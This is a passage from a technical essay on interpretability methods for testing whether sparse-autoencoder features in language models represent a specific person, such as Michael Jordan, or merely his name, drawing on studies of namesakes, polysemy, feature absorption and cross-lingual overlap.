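The study also covers the reverse case, in which one entity has several names. It measures difficulty by the average edit distance between an entity's names, as a share of the longer name's length. The forms of "Emmy Awards" differ little, while "Māori All Blacks" and "NZ Maori" differ a lot. Scores for varied names ran from 0.66 for GPT-2 to a little above 0.8 for the other models. But FastText, a set of fixed word vectors that ignore context, reached 0.61, so similar spelling may account for much of GPT-2's result. Scores fell when the names were very different. For example,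 the F1 score for the basketball club Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, was 0.5 in Llama-2 7B.

The choice of layer matters more for varied names than for shared ones. In Llama-2 7B, the score for varied names rose from 0.29 at layer 0 to 0.82 at layer 8, then fell to 0.64 at the last layer, where the score for shared names was still 0.88. Late layers thus kept namesakes apart but grouped an entity's different names less well, perhaps because they were predicting the next word.

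The separation is also related to the model's output. With prompts such as "[X] was founded in", Llama-2 7B gave its most common answer for an organisation 71% of the time when the organisation's names were similar, and 39% of the time when they were very different. The comparison used only 20 organisations in each group, and a model may simply have learned less about an organisation under its rarer names.

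### What those scores leave open

Shared names scored 0.67 even when Sakata and colleagues gave every occurrence of a name its own random 20-dimensional vector, so a score of 0.87 is a smaller improvement over chance than it seems. They call this separation coincidental. It probably arises partly because each mention helps to set the position of its own entity's centre. Much of the rise from 0.38 could therefore come from the occurrences becoming different in any way at all. Llama-2 7B already scored 0.81 at layer 1, so most of the increase happened in a single layer.

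The random vectors are not a fully fair comparison either, because they did not go through LDA. LDA uses the entity labels to choose its 20 directions, and can bring out a difference that makes up only a small part of the activation. A stricter control would put random vectors through the same procedure, and would choose the directions on one set of mentions and score them on another. It is reassuring that a linear classifier identified entities with an F1 of about 0.9 on the fifth of the data held out from its training, although it also used the 20 LDA dimensions.

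The larger limitation is that these results do not test single features. Each of the 20 numbers mixes everything in the activation. The clusters could separate the player from the statistician using features for sport, universities and California, even if the model had no Jordan feature. When Sakata and colleagues kept only one dimension, the F1 score for Llama-2 7B was 0.01; with five it was 0.51. Since no single dimension could sort thousands of entities, the low score is not evidence against features for single people, but these figures do not support such features either.

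A further experiment tested whether the model itself can use this information. Sakata and colleagues inserted the activation of a name at "X" in the question "Does X refer to A or B?", where B was the entity nearest to A in the activations, for example San Francisco for San Diego. Llama-2 13B chose correctly about 74% of the time with activations from early layers, against 50% by chance, so it can make some use of the information. But A and B have different names, so an activation that held only the string could pass this test. A better test would offer the correct bearer and a namesake as the options.

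### Single features and words with several meanings

Most of the evidence on single features comes from ordinary words. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) built a test from 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, as with "space" in a sentence about astronauts and one about a gap between teeth. For each pair, they checked whether the same SAE feature was the most active at the word in both sentences.

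Their figures for three publicly available SAEs imply these rates of agreement:

| SAE trained on | Same top feature, same meaning | Same top feature, different meaning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 32 points |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% | 4 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% | 4 points |

In all three models, the top feature usually stayed the same when the meaning changed. For Pythia and Gemma, the meaning made almost no difference, and with 556 pairs of each kind, a gap of 4 points could be due to chance. Both columns are necessary because an SAE whose features fired at random would almost never have the same top feature twice, so it would look excellent on the different-meaning pairs alone.

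This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that an SAE will separate namesakes by itself, but the test uses only the most active feature, which, as Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge, may have nothing to do with the word's meaning. A feature for the player could be the fifth most active on "Jordan", behind several that fire on any surname, and still separate him from the statistician. A researcher who already has a candidate feature should look at that feature's value, not its rank.

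In their own SAEs for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, different meanings more often had different top features from about layer 6 onwards. SAEs trained on attention output did better than others on these pairs but worse on same-meaning pairs, so part of their advantage may be that their top feature changes more often regardless of meaning. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) gives a further reason to avoid the last layer. In three models of up to 32 billion parameters, the activations for a word's two meanings were most distinct in the middle layers and became partly similar again later, even though the model's predictions differed most at the end. A similarity score from a late layer can therefore miss a difference that still affects the output.

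Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared the influence of the word with that of its meaning. Their design transfers easily to names:

| | Same bearer | Different bearers |
|---|---|---|
| Same name | "Jordan" and "Jordan", both the player | "Jordan" the player and "Jordan" the statistician |
| Different names | "Jordan" and "His Airness" | "Jordan" the player and "Duncan" |

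If $M$ is the average similarity of the activations in a pair, the relative weight of the name is

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{same name, different bearers}} - M_{\text{different names, same bearer}}}{M_{\text{same name, same bearer}} - M_{\text{different names, different bearers}}}$$

A positive $R$ means that sharing a name makes activations more similar than sharing a bearer does.

Ait Hou and Hwa computed this for 407 words in nine models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, using words in place of names and meanings in place of bearers. In all nine, a shared word counted for more than a shared meaning. In LLaMA-2 70B, for example, the average similarity was 0.117 for one word with two meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. $R$ generally fell with depth, from 0.74 to 0.29 in GPT-2, but stayed above zero. Synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, so these results probably overstate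 the effect of the shared word. Names would allow a cleaner comparison, because "Jordan" and "His Airness" can refer to exactly the same man.

Ait Hou and Hwa also measured single units with Cohen's $d$, the difference between a unit's average activations for the two meanings divided by the standard deviation within each. A researcher can use the same measure for the player and the statistician, and it needs no firing threshold. Ait Hou and Hwa called a unit sense-blind below 0.5 and sense-selective above 2. Fewer than 1% of neurons were selective, and some of those may have passed by chance because there were only 5 to 15 sentences per meaning. With five texts per bearer and roughly normal activations, about 1% of units that do not distinguish the bearers at all would exceed 2.

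Between 18% and 36% of the SAE features active on an ambiguous word were sense-blind, depending on the model and layer. Not all of these should be counted as name-token features. Ait Hou and Hwa's example, feature 5132 in an SAE for GPT-2, is sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and fires on 47.5% of all inputs. They conclude that it encodes the form of words. But it responds alike to "foot" and "church", so it is not tied to the form of either, and it seems closer to a feature that fires on almost anything. Testing a Jordan feature on texts that mention neither Jordan nor basketball would show whether it also fires this broadly.

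A bigger dictionary does not reliably solve the problem. Ait Hou and Hwa found nearly the same share of sense-blind features in dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 features. Minegishi and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 0.60 with about 6,000 features to 0.67 with about 49,000, but did not improve when they doubled the size again.

How the SAE was trained may matter more. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a feature that covers both "flash" as a sudden, brief event and the software Adobe Flash. Adding a training penalty that discourages features from being decomposable into others gave the two uses separate features. Likewise, if one SAE merges the player and the statistician, another SAE trained on the same model may still separate them.

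### Separating the player from basketball

The obvious texts for an ambiguous-name test put the player on a basketball court and the statistician in a university, so a feature that responds to basketball in general would pass perfectly. The same confound affects the results on whole activations. Sentences about the country Georgia tend to mention Tbilisi and sentences about the US state tend to mention Atlanta, so activations that carried only the general subject of the sentence would also form separate clusters.

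The solution is to vary the man and the subject independently. The rates in brackets are invented, and each stands for a whole group of such texts:

| | Basketball text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| The player | After a sixth title with the Chicago Bulls, Michael Jordan (0.95) | In 1994 the Birmingham Barons baseball team had a famous new outfielder, Michael Jordan (0.80) |
| The statistician | Courtside at the basketball game sat the Berkeley statistician Michael Jordan (0.30) | In Berkeley's statistics department, Michael Jordan (0.05) |

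Call the rates $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row. The obvious test compares only $a$ with $d$, and that difference is a sum:

$$a - d = \underbrace{\tfrac12\left[(a - c) + (b - d)\right]}_{\text{effect of the bearer}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\left[(a - b) + (c - d)\right]}_{\text{effect of the topic}}$$

Here, 0.70 of the 0.90 difference comes from the bearer and 0.20 from the topic. A pure basketball feature that fired at a rate of 0.95 on the left and 0.05 on the right would also score 0.90 on the obvious test, but all of it would come from the topic.

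The baseball text has its own weakness, because a feature for sport in general, or for athletes, would also fire on it. Texts about the player's business dealings, such as his shoe deal with Nike or his share in a NASCAR team, help rule out those features.

A model can recall the player's sport from his name, as *Fact Finding* showed for Pythia, so even a text about business doesn't completely rule out the influence of basketball. The test should therefore also include a similar text about another basketball player, such as "The co-founder of a film production company, LeBron James". If the feature fires there too, it is probably responding to the recalled sport.

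The example of the statistician at the game can mislead in the other direction. Basketball words before the name make the model more likely to take him for the player, so a rate of 0.30 could mean that the feature responds somewhat to basketball or that the model misidentified him in some texts. Asking the model for his profession, as in the earlier check, helps distinguish these explanations. So does using an invented name in the same sentence, such as "Courtside at the basketball game sat the Berkeley statistician Daniel Price". Price doesn't share the player's name, so the model has no namesake to confuse him with. If the feature still fires at about 0.30, the basketball words are enough to explain the rate.

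A feature that passes all these controls may still depend on the name. In the grid, every text about the player uses the name "Michael Jordan", so a feature could pass by responding to that name only when it refers to the player, even if it stays at zero on "His Airness".

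## One bearer, several names and descriptions

To test whether a feature needs the name, a researcher can reverse the design by referring to the player in every text and changing only the words used for him. A referent feature should keep firing as the words change, while a name-token feature should stop when the name is replaced.

### From a misspelling to a pronoun

The changes work best in steps, because each step removes something that a rival reading needs:

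| Step | Example | What firing rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | The Chicago Bulls drafted Micheal Jordon | A feature for the exact spelling |
| Surname alone | After a sixth title with the Chicago Bulls, Jordan | A feature that needs the full name |
| Nickname | His Airness | A feature that needs "Michael" or "Jordan" |
| Title | The Most Valuable Player of the 1998 NBA Finals | A feature for a list of his names and nicknames |
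| Description | The basketball star who spent 1994 playing baseball for the Birmingham Barons | A feature for stock phrases about him |
| Pronoun | Michael Jordan met Serena Williams, and he | A feature that needs distinctive words at the token where it fires |

None of these steps rules out the topic reading, so each text needs a matching text about somebody else. Award titles make such matches easy to write. Jordan was the Most Valuable Player of the Finals in 1996, 1997 and 1998, Hakeem Olajuwon in 1995 and Tim Duncan in 1999. The five texts differ only in the last digit of the year, so a general basketball feature should respond to them alike. A feature for the Chicago Bulls could still pass, because the Bulls won the Finals in the same three years as Jordan won the award, so Scottie Pippen is needed as a control here too.

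A feature that responds to both "Michael Jordan" and "His Airness" may still be responding to names rather than to the person, because the nickname is also a fixed string and the feature could respond to each string separately. Descriptions that the researcher writes from scratch are better evidence, since the same wording is unlikely to appear in the model's training data.

Pronouns come last in the table because "he" contains nothing of the name, but they may be easier for the model than descriptions because attention can copy information from "Jordan" a few words earlier. A feature might also stay active for a while after the name. Comparing "and he" with "and she" in the sentence about Serena Williams distinguishes these cases, because a lingering feature fires on both pronouns, while a feature for Jordan fires only on "he". The researcher can remove the name altogether by replacing it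 with a description.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* reports a neuron for Barack Obama that still responds when his name is spelled differently. Sakata and colleagues found that full activation vectors group an entity's varied names fairly well, but descriptions that contain no name are a harder test.

### Features that fire when the word is absent

The best-described case is a medical one from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using a transcoder with 30 million features that covers all the model's layers. They gave the model a short description of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They then had it complete a sentence stating which one other symptom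 to ask about.

The model's two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Several features connected with preeclampsia were active, although the prompt never used the word. Some of them fire most strongly on the word itself, while others fire on discussions of the symptoms or on any text about the condition.

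Lindsey and colleagues grouped all of these features and set their values to a negative multiple of the originals. Features for further symptoms of preeclampsia switched off, and the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite. That symptom is associated with disorders of the bile system, which the model had also represented as a possible diagnosis.

So a feature whose strongest examples all contain a word can be active when that word is absent. A researcher who had read only those examples might well have called it a name-token feature. The intervention shows that the group of features affected the answer, but not how much of that effect came from the features whose strongest examples contain the word. The preeclampsia features may also be responding to the general topic rather than to preeclampsia itself. Their strongest inputs were features for pregnancy, followed by those for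 blood pressure. We would need a similar case with a different complication of pregnancy to see how specific the response is.

In another of their cases, a woman has a sudden, severe headache, and the model asks about a stiff neck. Features for meningitis symptoms are active alongside those for a brain haemorrhage, although meningitis is not a particularly likely diagnosis. A description can thus activate features for things that only resemble what it describes, so a description of Jordan might activate a feature for Pippen.

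### Why a diagnosis is only an analogy

The medical prompt refers to a woman and her symptoms, not to preeclampsia. The model infers preeclampsia as the most likely explanation, and that inference might be wrong. "The basketball star who spent 1994 playing baseball for the Birmingham Barons" refers to Jordan whether or not the model identifies him.

Preeclampsia is also a condition that many people have, and ordinary medical writing about it lists the same symptoms. The topic and the bearer are therefore nearly the same for a condition, but they differ for a person such as Jordan, because most writing about basketball isn't about him and some facts about him have nothing to do with basketball.

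A second example from Lindsey and colleagues is closer to the case of a person, because the description "the state containing Dallas" picks out one particular thing. When they gave the model "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Texas became active, although the prompt doesn't name Texas. Suppressing the features for Dallas weakened the Texas features. But Dallas and Texas appear together so often that association alone could produce much of the same activity.

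*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) is one of two studies from 2026 that looked for the unnamed entity in whole activations. It used questions with an unnamed middle step, like Texas in the Dallas prompt, and applied the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into next-word probabilities as if that layer were the last. By layer 5 of the trained model, the unnamed entity had a high probability at the end of its description. This supports reading a feature at a description's last token.

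Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, gave three small open models descriptions of 200 everyday objects that left out their names. Each description ended with "This object is called". He compared the activation at "called" with the activation after the object's name, and ranked this name against ten others of similar familiarity and length. In all nine combinations of model and type of description, the right name ranked higher than chance, and copying activations from the description into another prompt made the model more likely to produce the right name.

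The result is weaker than "all nine" suggests. Copying worked best when it included the activations of the whole description, which is close to copying the description itself. Copying a single position halfway through the model had only a weak effect, and a third method, which inserted the activation into a new prompt and read off the next word, stayed near chance. A model that has just read "called" is also about to output a name, so some of the signal may reflect the next word more than the object.

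Most of the evidence about people is behavioural. In *ShadowBench*, for example, Qwen3-8B answered questions about people it knew only from a description. The features for Margaret Thatcher and others in Claude 3 Sonnet are uncertain evidence because most of the printed examples include the surname. Some features for people could plausibly fire on descriptions without a name, but the cases of the objects and the diagnosis don't establish that they do.

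### When the feature stays silent

Suppose a feature fires on "Michael Jordan" but not on the description of him that mentions the Birmingham Barons. The feature may be responding to the string. But the model may also have failed to identify Jordan from the description, or the SAE may represent him partly through another feature.

Models often misjudge whether two expressions refer to the same person, even when both are names. Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, collected 601 pairs of a person's usual name and an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname, and asked models whether both names belonged to the same person. With English questions and names in Latin letters, Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 56% of the matching pairs but rejected 99.6% of the pairs that named different people. Gemma 2 2B accepted 98% of the matching pairs but rejected only 41.5% of the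 non-matching ones.

Qwen leans towards "no" and Gemma towards "yes", so their answers alone are unreliable. In a related test with 374 people, Malayalam questions and names in Latin letters, Qwen accepted 49% of the matching pairs. Yet its preference for "yes" over "no" was stronger for a matching pair than for a non-matching one 99% of the time, so it had information about which pairs matched that its answers didn't show.

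Some of that information may be about spelling, since many aliases resemble the usual name. When Gopal and colleagues wrote the pairs in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, a classifier that only compared the two strings reached a balanced accuracy of 93%. An open question about the person is therefore a better check than a yes-or-no question about two names.

### Splitting and absorption

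A larger SAE can split one feature into several, as with "bank". A Jordan feature might split into one for his basketball career and one for his business dealings. Each would fail to activate on half the texts about him, and a researcher who tested only the basketball feature could mistake it for a topic feature.

In absorption, a feature that looks general fails to fire on some cases because a more specific feature fires instead. This can reduce the SAE's training loss, so training favors it. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "math" feature that doesn't fire on algebra because an "algebra" feature does. Likewise, a feature for a person can fail to fire on a nickname that has its own feature.

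Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the direction for the player and $\mathbf{v}$ the direction for the phrase "His Airness", perpendicular to each other and both of length 1. Suppose that the relevant part of the activation is $\mathbf{u}$ at "Jordan" and $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$ at the nickname. The SAE can rebuild the second activation perfectly in two ways:

- With two features, one for each direction and each with a value of 1, the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$.
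- With one feature whose direction is $(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v})/\sqrt{2}$ and whose value is $\sqrt{2}$, the penalty is only $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$.

The cheaper solution requires the player feature to stay silent at the nickname. Encoder weights of $\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}$ with no bias achieve this:

$$\mathbf{u}\cdot(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}) = 1, \qquad (\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v})\cdot(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

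So the player feature fires on "Jordan" but not on "His Airness". The model represents the player by $\mathbf{u}$ in both places, which means the SAE causes the difference.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured feature splitting and absorption using features for the first letter of a word, in SAEs for Google's Gemma models. It used k-sparse probing, which trains a classifier that may use only $k$ features. For words beginning with L, two features did clearly better than one, which suggests that the feature had split. For N, the second feature added little. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates of absorption. First letters are a convenient test because the right answer is always known, but the rates may differ for features that represent people.

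### How often features miss

Tian and colleagues measured how often such misses happen, using ten generated texts for each feature. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features, 1,347 of the features they tested had clear labels according to an automated score. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of their texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

Bad imitations don't seem to explain the misses. Human judges who didn't know where the texts came from rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of additional real examples.

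The miss rate is only 6% (82 of 1,347), but the study leaves out many features that matter here. It excluded any feature with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, which would remove features for most people. It also excluded features that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples. For the widest SAEs, this second filter removed 79% of the remaining features.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found another reason a feature can be inactive in TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. A feature can drop out because other features now score higher, even if its score has barely changed. In one of their examples, a feature ranked 128th, the last rank kept, fell to 155th when the text was paraphrased.

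One study trained SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often a feature active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. As the SAE grew from 3,072 to 12,288 features and $k$ from 32 to 128, the rate fell from 0.65 to 0.585 for rare features and from 0.998 to 0.956 for common ones. The rare features were active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, still far more often than one would expect of a feature for a single person. Each measurement also averaged the activations over a whole text, so the rates don't apply directly to the last token of a name.

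The two studies differ on what makes features unreliable. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell in wider SAEs, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million, and rose when more features were active at once. Huang and colleagues varied width and $k$, the number of features active at once, separately. They found that width made little difference and that a larger $k$ made rare features less reliable. The studies used different types and sizes of SAE and tested different features, so there is no safe rule for choosing an SAE in advance. In a TopK SAE, it is worth recording the feature's score before the cutoff as well as its final value.

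### A second training run

The features also depend on the SAE's random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only these values for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and found that just 30% of the features were shared between runs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half reappeared in at least 95% of them, and a tenth in 5% or fewer. This average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the model is smaller, the dictionary has only 16,384 features, and the matching rule lets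 several features share one match.

The unstable features were more often tied to surface form. Their automatic labels mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. But many stable features also respond to single words, so a Jordan feature that reappears in every run is not necessarily a referent feature.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across training runs, but the directions they jointly covered did. Different runs seem to divide the same region of the model's activations in different ways. One run might have a single feature for Jordan where another has three, so testing one feature could give different answers about the same model depending on which SAE it came from.

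### Separating the explanations

As with namesakes, the researcher should first check which person the model identifies from each description, by asking a question about that person. "In which city was the basketball star who spent 1994 playing baseball for the Birmingham Barons born?" is a good question, because the answer, New York, is neither in the description nor an obvious guess from it. The model has to answer immediately, without written reasoning. Otherwise it may work out the name step by step, and a correct answer would then be little evidence of what it had represented at the end of the description.

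*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* took a similar precaution in one experiment, scoring an intervention only on the 109 of 262 questions that the model already answered correctly when they included the name. A model may still be able to identify someone it fails to name, so Cárdenas Piepereit also had his models choose the right description of an object from four options. If a model fails the question about Jordan's birthplace, a choice between descriptions can show whether it has information that it failed to produce.

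The next step is to test a group of features. K-sparse probing can find one: train the classifier to separate texts about Jordan from texts about other people, allow it one feature, then two, then three, and stop when another feature no longer helps. The training texts need to include descriptions, or the classifier may pick only features for his name. The results might look like this, with invented counts and new texts that played no part in choosing the group:

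| Descriptions | Single feature fires | Any of three features fires |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan, model identifies him | 21 of 35 (0.60) | 32 of 35 (0.91) |
| Jordan, model does not identify him | 1 of 15 (0.07) | 2 of 15 (0.13) |
| Other players, model identifies them | 2 of 50 (0.04) | 6 of 50 (0.12) |

The single feature fires at a rate of 0.44 over all 50 descriptions of Jordan. Excluding the cases where the model itself fails removes many of the misses, and counting the other two features as well removes most of the rest. Without these adjustments, the low rate would suggest strong dependence on the name.

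The texts in the middle row are also about Jordan's life, so a topic feature should fire on many of them whether or not the model identifies him. The low rate is some evidence against a topic feature, but there are only 15 texts, and the descriptions that the model fails to identify may also mention basketball less.

A group of features has more chances to fire by mistake than a single feature. The researcher should therefore build a group of the same size for another player, such as Pippen, and measure how often it fires on descriptions of Jordan.

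If the model identifies Jordan but no feature in the group activates, the string reading becomes much more likely, especially if a second SAE gives the same result. The SAE may still have missed something, since its reconstruction leaves out part of the activation. A linear classifier trained on the raw activations can check for this. If the classifier detects Jordan in new descriptions where the SAE's features don't, the activations contain the information and the SAE has failed to isolate it.

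## The same bearer in other languages and scripts

Replacing a name with a nickname or a description changes only a few words of an English sentence, while translating the sentence changes nearly all of them and keeps it about the same person. Translation may therefore be a better test of whether a feature needs the name, but that depends on how the other language writes the name, since some translations leave "Michael Jordan" unchanged.

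### What a translation leaves in place

French and German newspapers spell "Michael Jordan" the same way English ones do. A feature for the string will therefore fire in a French article about the player, so a feature's firing there is not evidence that it responds to the person rather than the name.

A change of script is a harder test. The Japanese form of the surname, ジョーダン (Jōdan), shares no characters with "Jordan", but it is a transliteration, which writes the sound of the name in another script. A model that has learned how the scripts correspond could link the two forms by sound without identifying anyone, so a feature that fires on both may still be responding to a name.

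Only a translated name shares neither spelling nor sound with the original. Germany is Niemcy in Polish and Saksa in Finnish. People's names are rarely translated, so for Michael Jordan the nearest equivalent is a translated description, such as the one about the Birmingham Barons.

*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a benchmark of historical names from the Mongol world, treats matching names and matching people as separate problems. Different people can have corresponding names, and the names recorded for one person can still be spelled very differently after transliteration.

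Translation also leaves the topic reading open, so each language needs its own texts about Scottie Pippen and LeBron James.

### Languages that divide "Jordan"

The strongest design uses languages with different words for the things that English calls Jordan:

| Language | The country | The player's surname |
|---|---|---|
| English | Jordan | Jordan |
| French | Jordanie | Jordan |
| Arabic | الأردن (al-Urdun) | جوردان (Jūrdān) |
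| Chinese | 约旦 (Yuēdàn) | 乔丹 (Qiáodān) |
| Japanese | ヨルダン (Yorudan) | ジョーダン (Jōdan) |
| Serbian, in Latin letters | Jordan | Džordan |

Serbian is especially useful because the English string "Jordan" is its name for the country, not the player. A feature that responds to the string should therefore activate on Serbian text about the country but not on text about the player, and a feature that responds to the player should do the opposite.

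The design also exposes a possibility that an ordinary translation test would miss. If a model converts foreign words into English internally, it could have a feature for the English word "Jordan" that fires on 乔丹 and 约旦 alike. A researcher who translated only texts about the player would see the feature fire in Chinese and take it for a referent feature. The four readings predict the following:

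| Text | String "Jordan" | English word "Jordan", in any language | Surname, in any script | Bearer: the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese: 乔丹, the player | no | fires | fires | fires |
| Chinese: 乔丹, the statistician | no | fires | fires | no |
| Chinese: 约旦, the country | no | fires | no | no |
| Serbian: Džordan, the player | no | fires | fires | fires |
| Serbian: Jordan, the country | fires | fires | no | no |

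As the second row shows, Chinese writes the country Jordan and the surname differently, but it writes the surname of all three Michael Jordans as 乔丹. The test therefore still needs texts about the statistician. These are easier to write in Chinese and Japanese, where a relative clause comes before its noun, so the equivalent of "Jordan, who teaches statistics at Berkeley" naturally puts the clue before the name.

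A tokenizer may cut the French "Jordanie" into "Jordan" and "ie", and a string feature could then fire on the first piece. Serbian nouns take case endings, so both names should stay in the nominative.

The idea behind the design is older than SAEs. In *One Homonym per Translation*, Hauer and Kondrak (2019) studied words with unrelated meanings, such as the two kinds of "bank", and mapped nearly three thousand English homonyms to senses in the dictionary database WordNet. The title refers to the pattern that a given translation goes with only one of the homonyms. Names don't always fit this pattern. Jordan the country and Jordan the surname both go back to the river Jordan, and Hindi usually has जॉर्डन for both, so the researcher has to check the forms language by language. *When Names Cross Scripts* describes ParaNames, a collection of about 140 million names for 16.8 million entities in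 more than 400 languages, which is a good place to look for further cases. One is Georgia, which in Russian is Грузия (Gruziya) for the country and Джорджия (Dzhordzhiya) for the US state.

None of the multilingual studies discussed below ran this test on a feature. They do show how often features in general still activate when the text is translated, and how much weight to give the interpretation that a feature responds to the English word.

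### The measurements on Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known experiments, by Lindsey and colleagues, concern ordinary words. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same short prompt in English, French and Chinese, asking for the opposite of "small". For each prompt they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features influence one another and the answer. They then pruned the features that had little influence.

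In all three graphs, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while other features tracked the language of the prompt and selected the word in that language. Of the 27 features in the parts that Lindsey and colleagues called multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were in all three pruned graphs. So another 10 were active in every language but, in at least one, had too little influence on the answer to survive the pruning. A referent feature for Jordan has to be active in every language and influence the answer in every language, and firing in Chinese would establish only that it is active there.

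They also replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt. The model then gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of each prompt. Many other features seemed to fire only on the words themselves, and the researchers chose the features with the most influence on the answer. So a single word can activate both sorts of features, as "alone" did in Claude 3 Sonnet.

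To see how general the sharing was, they took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them, and recorded which features fired anywhere in each version. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features active in a paragraph and its translation, their overlap is the intersection over union, also called the Jaccard similarity:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose an English paragraph activates 10 features and its Chinese translation activates 8, of which 6 are the same. The union has $10 + 8 - 6 = 12$ features, so the overlap is $6/12 = 0.50$. If an unrelated Chinese paragraph also activates 8 features but shares only 3 with the English one, the overlap is $3/15 = 0.20$. This comparison is needed because some features fire on almost any text. When two sets are equally large, an overlap of $J$ means that they share $2J/(1+J)$ of their features, so an overlap of 0.50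 means that they share two thirds.

Lindsey and colleagues measured the overlap between translations at every layer. It was low in the first and last layers and much higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, with the clearest increase for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs without a common alphabet. Anthropic's summary for general readers also reports that shared circuitry increases with scale.

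These figures pool many features, so an English paragraph about Jordan could overlap strongly with its Chinese translation through features for sport, dates and retirement, even if the supposed Jordan feature fired only in English. To test a single feature, the researcher has to compare how often it fires on mentions of the player in each language.

### Overlap in open models

Script is easier to separate from language in Serbian, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and conversion between them is mechanical. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) tested 30 Serbian sentences on Google's Gemma 3 models, which ranged from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The SAE features active at the end of a sentence overlapped by 0.58 on average between the two scripts, against 0.28 for unrelated sentences. In the smallest model the figures were 0.50 and about 0.42, so switching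 scripts changed the active features nearly as much as switching sentences. In the largest they were 0.65 and about 0.21.

The same author repeated the work with 300 sentences and more comparisons. In Gemma 3 27B, Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, found these averages over all layers:

| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | A Serbian sentence in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
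| Wording | An English sentence and an English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | A Serbian and a Russian sentence, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| All three | An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |

Sentences that shared only their meaning had an overlap of 0.39, well above the chance level of 0.13 for unrelated English and Russian sentences. The overlap for these same-meaning sentences peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Script had the smallest effect on overlap.

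The study then turned to single features, which is closer to what a test of a Jordan feature requires. Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose automatic labels described content. He then counted how often they failed to fire on other versions of the sentence:

| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
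|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, a feature labelled "political leaders" did not respond to the Cyrillic version of a sentence about a leader called Hu. At layer 40, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" did not respond to the Cyrillic version of a sentence about the skier Maciej Krezel.

The gap between English and Serbian is probably exaggerated, because the features were selected for firing on the English original and a Russian version. The selection used neither Serbian script, so it did not exaggerate the gap between them. Karne attributes the gaps to the training data, which he thinks contained less Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin letters, and less Serbian overall than Russian or English. The order of the results fits this explanation, but he did not have the training data to check it.

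A Jordan feature could fail to activate on Џордан, the Cyrillic form, because the model's training data included little Serbian Cyrillic. The test is fairer in languages with a lot of training text, and it works better at a middle layer than at a late one.

### Features that belong to one language

Some features do the opposite and respond to a language whatever the subject. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, using texts in 15 languages. A feature counted as specific to a language if it met three conditions:

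- It fired on more than 10% of the tokens in that language.
- It fired in at least 98% of the example texts in that language.
- It fired less than half as often in any other language.

Researchers found 540 language-specific features, mostly in the middle and late layers. Turning up the features for a language could shift the model's output into that language, and counting which features fired identified the language of a text about as well as a standard classifier.

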